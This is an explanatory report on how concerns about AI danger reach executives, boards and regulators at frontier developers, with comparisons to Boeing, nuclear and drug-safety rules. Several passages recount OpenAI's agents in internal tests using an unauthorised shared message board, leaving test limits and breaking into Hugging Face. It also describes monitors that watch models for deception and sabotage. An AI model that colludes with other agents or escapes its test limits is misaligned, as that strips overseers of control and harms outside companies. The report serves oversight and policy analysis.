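Until 2024, the best-known rules on speaking up at an AI company forbade it. That May, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released former employees from the terms. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had restricted criticism and said it would not enforce those terms.

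In June 2024, 13 OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risk, to support a culture of open criticism, and to create an anonymous way for employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Most controversially, they asked companies not to punish employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after every other route had failed.

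California granted part of this in September 2025 with a law called SB 53. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest rules cover those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In January 2026 OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions, though that count is almost certainly out of date.

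These large developers must let certain employees report a danger anonymously inside the company. Every month, the company must tell the person who made the report how it is responding. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused, according to *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025). The monthly reply addresses the belief that speaking up changes nothing, a common reason for silence among the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed.

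The law protects two kinds of report differently:

| What the employee reports | Who has protection |
|---|---|
| A breach of the law, including a false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the company's own safety framework | Any employee |
| A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law | Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |

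Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of a few kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

Luskin calls this threshold arbitrary and too high, and points out that the main US law protecting people who report financial misconduct sets no minimum loss. LawAI worries that employees cannot calculate such a figure for a new kind of risk and will stay quiet to be safe. An engineer who had foreseen how OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face might not have qualified, because the breach killed nobody and there is no sign that it cost a billion dollars. To be protected, the engineer would then have had to show that OpenAI was breaking the law, for example by ignoring its own framework.

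Contractors and outside evaluators are also generally not covered, although AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, though an employee can also sue. LawAI found that an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under that provision if the company identified and fired them.

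Without a threshold, employees could take any internal disagreement to the government, along with the company's secrets. But reports that stay inside the company don't need the same threshold, because the secrets are safe there and a short conversation could resolve most false alarms. New York protects employees who report a danger that threatens even one person.

Quarterly reports are also slow. Agents broke into Hugging Face less than seven weeks after an OpenAI team first saw them using the message board. A report filed in late May could have reached the directors only after the break-in, even if the company had fully complied.

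### What do the companies promise their staff?

SB 53 sets a minimum, and companies can offer more. Their published policies differ mainly in how clearly they specify who receives a technical concern.

| Company | What it has published | What outsiders cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A policy on raising concerns, with an anonymous hotline (2024), and a plan for escalating misbehaviour by models (2026) | Who receives a concern about a test that is still running, and how soon they must answer |
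| Anthropic | A route to its Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive outside that officer's control, with quarterly updates to the board (2026) | What happens to a danger that does not breach the safety policy |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils that review the results of safety tests (2025), alongside Google's general helpline | How a single researcher would get a concern to those councils |
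| Meta | A company-wide line for complaints | Whether concerns about models go to anyone with technical expertise |
| xAI | A statement that staff may tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety (2025) | How the company handles a concern inside |

Anthropic's policy is the most specific about who receives a concern. It gives employees a second route besides the officer, which matters because the officer may be the person an employee wants to complain about. The NRC's dissenters don't have a choice of route at the first stage.

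But these are promises, and none of the companies has published a record of how its channel has worked that is comparable to the NRC's case summaries. Readers can't find out how many technical concerns staff raised last year, how long the answers took, or how many concerns changed a decision. The companies could publish those numbers without revealing secrets.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI changed what happens when its monitors flag dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes these monitors as automated systems that read its models' written reasoning and actions during training and testing. They look for behaviour such as deception, sabotage or attempts to get around security.

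When a monitor finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as one about a model crossing a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

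The rule reverses the burden of proof that Boisjoly and Rocha could not meet. Because uncertainty is itself the condition for pausing, a junior employee doesn't have to decide at 3 a.m. whether a worry justifies delaying a release. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, so an hour's delay would have left plenty of time.

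Deciding what counts as a false alarm is difficult. The responders on 27 June could easily have recorded their alert as a false positive, because it came from a hacking test. The new rule would have stopped that test only if the responders knew that a shared message board was outside the test's limits.

OpenAI plans to settle such questions with a list of severity levels, each with a set response. Escalation is meant to follow attempts to cross a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and attacks on other companies' security controls. The company also says it will specify who can pause or end the activity, who can isolate a system, who tells affected outsiders and who approves a restart. In August most of this was still a plan. The decision to restart may matter as much as the decision to pause or end the activity, since the agents set up a new message board the day after OpenAI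 resumed its tests.

The thirty-minute clock also starts with an automated alert. OpenAI says that its protocol will cover misbehaviour that employees notice, but it promises only to escalate such cases "appropriately". The two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring were warning that the company might miss an incident, not reporting one, and a rule that depends on alerts cannot help with a danger that the monitors do not detect.

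### Assessors with a desk in the building

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators can find problems themselves, and they could also give employees a way to raise warnings without going through their own managers.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. But the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

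Anthropic soon used its power to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is sensible, and a competitor's gain could itself be a safety problem. But without that evidence, readers have to take METR's word for the conclusions.

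METR could at least tell readers what kind of evidence was missing. Its earlier review of several companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, offered participants a "silent exit option", and METR made some cuts without marking each one. METR, which can work only by invitation, acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced how it designed that process.

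OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of two of them are public in some detail:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six people for four months | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
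| What OpenAI can remove | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits | Statements by employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the assessor can say about the limits | How redactions and refusals affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

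The Apollo terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from the statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which also says that Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI.

Transluce has the clearest route to the top. It can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. The committee will also receive the full findings, unredacted, so directors can read the assessors' own words even if the public learns little, much as the president reads those of the laboratory directors. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, though, because an internal model drove the attack on Hugging Face.

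The arrangements are much less useful to an employee with a warning. Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages.

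OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. The company has real secrets to protect, but an employee who approaches an assessor because they are afraid of their manager is unlikely to be reassured that the company must hear about it first. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October probably made such an approach look even riskier. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, presents the dismissals as proof that companies cannot regulate themselves.

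*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal practice for security holes, since publishing early would help attackers. But in a dispute about whether it is safe to keep training a model, the delay could last until the training is over.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors report first to a named executive responsible for safety, then take serious or unresolved concerns to the board, and in exceptional cases go to the government. METR's first assessment at Anthropic described no such procedure. Anthropic did fix one gap in its monitoring within 24 hours, but a company is most likely to cooperate when the fix is easy, and the escalation procedure is meant for findings that would stop a launch.

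### What do the better channels have in common?

Aviation offers the best evidence for giving concerns to someone who has no power to punish and no stake in the answer. Pilots who distrusted the FAA wrote to NASA in enormous numbers, and a channel can work only if people use it. Szilard's petition and the concern in the NRC's strainer case went instead to people whose own work or plans they threatened.

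Fewer examples support a duty to answer in writing. The best is still Richard Shay's minority opinion on the Polaris missile, which led to changes much faster than the Fowler letter did, though the procedure was not the only reason.

An answer also has to come in time to matter, so the deadline should depend on how fast the danger develops. That was two months at Palo Verde and a few days at OpenAI. When an answer will take longer, a temporary halt allows more time, as it did before STS-119. OpenAI has adopted this approach for its most severe alerts, but the rule is too new to have a track record.

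Good evidence, from the Columbia slide to the Archegos committees, shows that warnings lose force when other people summarise them. There is much less evidence that sending the original words upward solves the problem. By law, the stockpile letters go up in their original wording, but they have yet to carry very unwelcome news. A director who receives an engineer's full report may also need help to understand it.

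Protection from retaliation has the weakest record, although laws and company policies mention it most. A third of the NRC's staff did not feel able to raise any concern without fear, despite a ban on reprisals and decades of practice. The pilots' immunity works better partly because they can check that it holds. They know within months whether the FAA has suspended their licence, whereas an engineer who loses a promotion two years after filing a dissent may never find out why.

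## What must a board be told, and how can it check?

A board can overrule a chief executive, but its members may meet only every month or two, and they get most of their information from that executive. American courts have had to decide how hard directors must look for dangers nobody has told them about. The leading cases come from Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and many of the largest American companies are incorporated.

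### A duty to try

A 1996 case about a healthcare company called Caremark established the oversight duty. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them warnings, and they must respond to those warnings. They can break the duty by having no such system or by knowingly ignoring the one they have.

Shareholders who sue must show that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job. Directors who merely misjudge a risk do not break the duty. Because the suit is on the company's behalf, shareholders must also explain why the board could not decide fairly whether to bring it. Before they can question any witnesses, they usually have to give specific facts suggesting that at least half of the directors would probably be liable. The Caremark judge called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to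 win.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to the company and the directors had apparently not tried to monitor it. Blue Bell had recalled all its products after a listeria outbreak in which three people died, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Tests had found the bacteria in some of its plants, and managers had seen the results, but the minutes showed "no board-level discussion" of them (Skadden, 2019). The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

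Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* notes that courts soon applied the same reasoning to Clovis Oncology, a drug company that had broken FDA rules. Clovis was testing a lung cancer drug, and the trial's rules allowed it to count only confirmed cases of tumour shrinkage. The company also counted unconfirmed cases, which made the drug look better. Unlike Blue Bell's directors, who had heard too little, Clovis's directors allegedly received reports showing that the company was breaking the rules and did nothing.

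In January 2023 a Delaware court extended the duty to officers, the executives who run a company from day to day. Millard, Frank and colleagues, in *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Derivative Claims*, describe the suit, which accused a McDonald's executive, David Fairhurst, of consciously ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), the court reasoned partly that information reaches directors through officers, so an officer who withholds a serious warning may now be personally liable. The court still dismissed the shareholders' whole suit five weeks later, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023).

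### What Boeing's directors heard about the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position on the wing, and its nose tended to tilt up in flight. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. At first, MCAS acted only if the plane was both at a steep angle to the oncoming air and accelerating sharply upwards or downwards. In 2016 Boeing changed it so that a steep angle alone could set it off. MCAS read that angle from a single external sensor, which a bird or freezing weather could disable. If the sensor failed, the software could repeatedly force a level plane into a dive.

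In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the judge, Morgan Zurn, set out what the shareholders said people at Boeing knew, and what had reached the directors:

| When | What people at Boeing knew | What the directors heard |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Engineers proposed a way to detect false sensor readings, and managers rejected it over cost and pilot training | Nothing on record |
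| 2015 | An engineer asked whether one faulty sensor could set off MCAS | Nothing on record |
| After the 2016 change | A failure could be catastrophic if pilots took over ten seconds to respond, though Boeing assumed they would take four | Nothing on record |
| August 2017 | An alert meant to reveal a faulty sensor did not work on most of the planes | Nothing on record |
| November 2018, after the first crash | Boeing's own analysis agreed with the FAA that the risk of another crash was unacceptable | That the fleet was safe |

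Employees also warned about rushed production. In July 2018 Boeing's test and evaluation department wrote to executives that safety margins were eroding. The employee relations director forwarded the letter to the chief engineer but described it as mainly a request for better pay and benefits. The company had a Safety Review Board for such concerns, but middle managers ran it and it had no link to the board of directors.

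The first crash, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killed 189 people. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who also chaired the board, wrote to the directors a week later without mentioning MCAS. The directors first met 25 days after the crash, on a telephone call that Muilenburg had described as optional. Nobody took minutes, but the managers' notes for the call explained MCAS and a planned software update, so directors who joined may have heard about both. In February 2019 the board decided to delay any investigation of its own until the regulators had finished. On 10 March another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

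Boeing argued that its audit committee already dealt with risk and that the FAA had certified the plane. Zurn answered that the committee's charter never mentioned airplane safety and that satisfying a regulator does not show that a board has its own reporting system. Boeing's lawyer could not cite a written rule about which safety problems managers had to bring to the directors, and managers brought them when they thought it necessary.

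The shareholders also had unusually good evidence that the directors knew they had fallen short. Five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. Another director, David Calhoun, later told newspapers that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the plane, neither of which was true. Zurn let the claim proceed against the directors both for having no system and for ignoring the warning of the first crash. Boeing settled for $237.5 million, so no trial tested these allegations.

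### Better reports and four missing bolts

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off a Boeing 737 at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and had not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 the same judge dismissed the claim in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026). Boeing's lawyers, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, say the shareholders cannot refile it.

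By then, Boeing's directors discussed airplane safety at every meeting. The board had set up a safety committee in August 2019, five months after the second crash. Its members were independent directors with relevant expertise, and it met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, including a meeting within a day of the blowout.

The directors had seen many general warnings. They knew that many workers were inexperienced and that suppliers were sending defective parts. They learned from a 2023 report that employees were still wrongly certifying work as complete about as often as in 2021, despite new training. The shareholders filled 95 pages with such warnings, and Boeing replied that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Zurn agreed that these were mostly ordinary business risks, or problems that managers were already working on.

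The directors may never have received the most relevant warning in a useful form. The FAA had taken action several times over Boeing's policy on removing parts, and the workers had made no record of removing the bolts. The directors knew that the FAA had sent formal notices, but the shareholders could not show that anyone had told the directors what the notices were about.

The two Boeing rulings show the limits of the oversight duty. The settlement of the first suit required fuller safety reporting to the board, but the duty did not require the directors to draw the right conclusions from the reports. Courts largely leave business decisions such as production rates to directors, and Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) notes that Boeing's board had agreed to slow production for safety.

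The duty also gives boards a reason to produce paperwork. After the 2021 ruling, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advised boards to document their safety oversight in a form they could show to shareholders. The advice is sensible, but a board can follow it by collecting slides that nobody uses.

### How far does the duty reach AI?

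A Delaware court would probably treat the safety of a frontier developer's models as mission critical. It is harder to predict whether it would see a particular danger as a legal risk or a business risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. A director who ignored a report of such a violation would therefore be ignoring a breach of the law. A danger that the framework does not mention looks more like a business risk, and courts give directors far more freedom in handling business risks.

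The duty is also a poor defence against catastrophe because shareholders normally sue after the damage is done, to recover the company's losses. It is useful mainly for persuading directors to ask questions beforehand.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's boards can see and stop

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Helen Toner, one of those directors, later said that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A law firm that reviewed the removal later attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. Even so, a fixed schedule of safety reports would have given the directors something to check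 Altman's statements against.

Both companies now have more formal arrangements:

| Who | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | Evidence of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work | Make recommendations, which company leaders can reject |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors | Safety reviews of major models, and the outside assessor Transluce's unredacted findings | Require safeguards or halt a release |
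| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk assessments and staff reports of policy breaches | Approve or refuse plans to develop or release a model |
| Anthropic's board | Quarterly updates on those staff reports, and prompt notice of serious ones | Overrule or replace the chief executive |

OpenAI's committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's own board but can attend its meetings. The committee's power to halt a release would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which came from internal tests. It is less clear whether the committee could stop such a test or would hear about it in time.

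Staff can sometimes reach OpenAI's directors without a formal channel. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, had discussed his work on keeping models' reasoning readable with board members, according to Korbak and colleagues. Directors who want such conversations to continue will need to tell staff plainly that they may have them.

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the directors. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, so directors who delay a profitable model should not lose their seats for it. But the trust cannot halt a model itself. Anthropic's 2026 filing to sell shares to the public also left its founders with voting control, so outside shareholders have little say if they think the board is ignoring a danger.

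Much less is public about how catastrophic risks reach the boards above Google DeepMind, Meta's AI teams and xAI. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose directors must also oversee search, advertising and other businesses. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Elon Musk has long controlled xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on having an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent, three others scored 25 percent, and the remaining eight scored zero. These scores measure what companies have published, so some may do more in private.

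### An auditor who reports to the directors

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, requires more of boards than most companies' own policies do. A company that signs it must decide who is responsible for checking that it manages systemic risks adequately, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

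The code lets companies decide who checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a team of internal auditors who report directly to the board. Internal audit is standard at publicly listed companies and banks, but seven of the twelve AI companies in the comparison scored zero for it.

The auditors could examine the models, the systems around them or the way the company makes decisions. Testing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most and the results go out of date fastest. Checking whether a committee received the reports it should have is much cheaper, and the findings stay current longer. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest auditing different things at different intervals. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three could appear between annual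 audits.

One proposal is to have a permanent head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. This limits how many people see the company's secrets, but auditors on the payroll may be less independent. Frequent audits would also take time from the safety researchers whose work the auditors need to check.

An auditor might have helped the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring. Whether monitoring covers the newest models during tests is a factual question that an auditor could have answered for the directors, even if the executives had already rejected the warning. But someone has to direct auditors to the right risks. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had a corporate audit group and an annual review of its main risks, but according to Zurn, both concentrated on production and finance.

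### A report that directors can use

A good report on a tail risk can be short, provided that it is specific. Suppose a developer's agents might escape from a test and attack another company:

| Item | An unhelpful version | A usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "Amber" | A 2 to 10 percent chance in the next year, up from 1 to 5 percent last quarter, with the reasons for the change |
| Dissent | "The team discussed concerns" | Two of seven reviewers would stop the tests, and their own explanation is attached |
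| Near misses | "No incidents" | Three agents left the test network, and the same backup monitor caught all three |
| Overdue actions | "Improvements are under way" | A monitoring gap found in March was due for repair in May and is still open, with the name of the person responsible |
| Decision | "For information" | Continue, restrict or stop the tests, with the managers' recommendation and what would change it |

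A probability range would have been especially useful to Boeing's directors. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that, without a repair, MCAS would cause one fatal crash every two to three years across the existing fleet. If crashes occur at random at that rate and a repair takes six months, the chance of at least one more crash before the repair is ready is 15 to 22 percent. A director could see from that figure, without understanding flight control software, why the board should discuss grounding the plane.

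Near misses and overdue actions are useful because they are harder to dispute than a forecast and show whether a repair is working. Boeing's 2023 report on wrongly certified work gave directors a chance to ask why two years of effort had changed so little, and what would happen if the next year brought as little change.

A board should hear some news before the next report. Boeing, for example, now aims to tell its directors about significant safety incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable.

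Directors also need to check that the report is complete. They could ask the auditor to pick ten serious staff concerns at random each quarter and trace what happened to each. If managers were losing one in five, the auditor would find at least one lost concern 89 percent of the time. Directors should also meet some of the dissenters without the chief executive in the room.

### Could directors use it?

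Many directors could not tell a sound test of a dangerous model from a flawed one. Boeing's shareholders similarly complained that many board seats had gone to political insiders and people from finance. But directors needed no engineering expertise to ask the most important questions after the first crash, which were how likely another crash was and who had worked that out. Collins's proposal for a meeting on quality came from experience at Medtronic, a medical device maker, where board meetings began with product safety before turning to money.

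A board still needs some expertise, because managers can obscure a simple question with jargon. Boeing's settlement required at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. A developer's board should probably have at least three members who can read a model evaluation critically. They will not catch every error, just as Boeing's experts could not have spotted four missing bolts from the boardroom.

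A board's lack of independence is harder to fix than its lack of information. Muilenburg largely decided what Boeing's directors heard, and an auditor with direct access to them would have weakened that control. But better information is not much use to directors who lose their seats when they act on it. In 2023 OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, and most of them lost their seats within days. A board that expects to overrule a popular chief executive needs evidence it can show to staff and investors, which is another reason to record dissent and near misses in writing.

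Even a capable, independent board will sometimes be too slow. OpenAI's agents set up their second message board on 8 July 2026 and had broken into Hugging Face by 13 July. Many boards of directors need more than five days to arrange a meeting. The directors should therefore decide in advance who can stop a test and what level of danger requires stopping it. They can then use the regular report to check whether that person stopped tests when the danger reached that level.

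## When must a developer tell the government?

A board that knows about a danger can still decide not to tell anyone outside the company. Incident notification laws remove that choice by requiring a report to the authorities. American nuclear suppliers and chemical makers have had to make such reports since the 1970s. The first such requirements for AI developers took effect in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026. Neither clearly covered the two best-known break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026.

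### Three older duties

Under Part 21 of the US energy regulations, nuclear companies must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about dangerous defects. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about substantial risks. Drug companies must send safety reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) while they test a drug on people.

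| | Nuclear defects | Chemical risks | Drug trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Information "reasonably indicating" a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk | Evidence that the drug caused a serious, unexpected reaction, or findings that suggest a significant risk to people |
| Who is responsible | The company, its directors and its responsible officers | The company, and in some cases individual staff | The company running the trial |
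| Deadline | Two days after a director or officer learns of the defect, and 30 days for a written report | "Immediately", which the EPA interprets as 30 days | 15 days, or 7 if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening |
| Penalty | Fines, including for individuals, and criminal penalties for wilful violations | Civil and criminal penalties | The FDA can halt the trial |

eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* sets out the longer process that ends with the nuclear deadline. Once a company finishes documenting a fault in a part, it has 60 days to work out whether the fault could seriously reduce the protection of the public. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report within those 60 days. Once it confirms a defect, it has five working days to tell a director or responsible officer, who then has two days to notify the NRC. The whole process can take about 69 days, not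 counting the time spent documenting the fault.

An officer who knowingly fails to notify the NRC faces a personal fine. On its own, the fine could encourage officers to avoid hearing bad news, but the five-day rule makes it harder for them to stay uninformed. A nuclear supplier must have a procedure for informing someone at the top, whereas Boeing had no written rule about which safety problems managers had to bring to its directors.

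The chemical rule covers more people within a company. EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice* explains that employees who obtain information about a substantial risk must report it. If the company has a proper procedure, they can do this by telling a designated supervisor. The company must then tell them whether it sent the information to the EPA and, if it did not, that they have a protected right to send it themselves. The managers who run the procedure remain personally liable.

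Drug companies have to decide whether a drug may have caused a patient's illness. According to eCFR's *IND safety reporting* (IND stands for "investigational new drug"), a single case of liver injury can be enough to suggest that it did, because liver injury is rare and often caused by drugs. If the illness is more common, the company has to compare how often it occurs in patients who take the drug and in those who do not, as Merck did with heart attacks in the VIGOR trial.

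The 15 days start when the company determines that the information qualifies, so a slow decision can delay the report. FDA's *IND Application Reporting Safety Reports* describes a stricter deadline, which runs from the day the company first receives the information.

### Why some rules do not wait for harm

All three rules can apply before anyone is hurt. Suppose a company sells the same valve to twelve nuclear plants and then finds cracks in one batch. If it had to report only accidents, the NRC might not hear about the cracks until a valve failed. Because the company must report the cracks, all twelve plants can check their valves before one fails.

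With chemicals the delay could be much longer. If a solvent causes cancer 20 years after exposure, a company that waits for the first illnesses will have exposed workers for two decades. Drug companies must therefore report animal and laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people.

The EPA also sets a lower threshold for reporting when the possible harm is more serious. It normally considers both how serious an effect is and how likely people are to suffer it. For the most serious health effects, it gives little weight to how much of the chemical people encounter, and it is enough that the chemical is on the market. This is a sensible way to treat an unlikely catastrophe, because the first report of actual harm may come too late. Reports of harm work well for common accidents, where the first few can help prevent the rest.

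### What AI developers must report

Most of the duty in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies only after harm. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
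- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. If spies stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to an injury or a catastrophe.

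The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the state. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

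Another duty in SB 53 is closer to the nuclear and chemical rules. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally and send summaries of those assessments to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Officials can therefore learn about a danger before a model is released, but only from the company's own summary.

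Other governments have adopted similar duties:

| Law | In force | Who receives the report | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
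| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | European AI Office | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

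In all four cases the company is responsible for reporting. Unlike the nuclear rule, none of these laws gives directors and officers a personal duty to notify the authorities. California's SB 53 requires smaller developers to report incidents too, but it lets the state fine only large ones.

New York amended its RAISE Act before the law took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators change it, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment brought the law closer to California's and gave a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to write detailed rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes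 that the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer identifies the incident.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that uses nearly the same definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the main addition as a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

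Illinois's law is also unusually clear about when its deadline starts. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred. Investigating further after that point does not extend the deadline.

The EU's AI Act applies when the most capable general-purpose models are involved in deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights. Companies that sign the code of practice agree to report an incident within a set time of learning that their model was involved: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for most other serious harm.

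The five-day rule could cover a break-in that injured nobody, which makes the code broader than the American laws. But the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear whether a developer must report an agent that escapes from an internal test.

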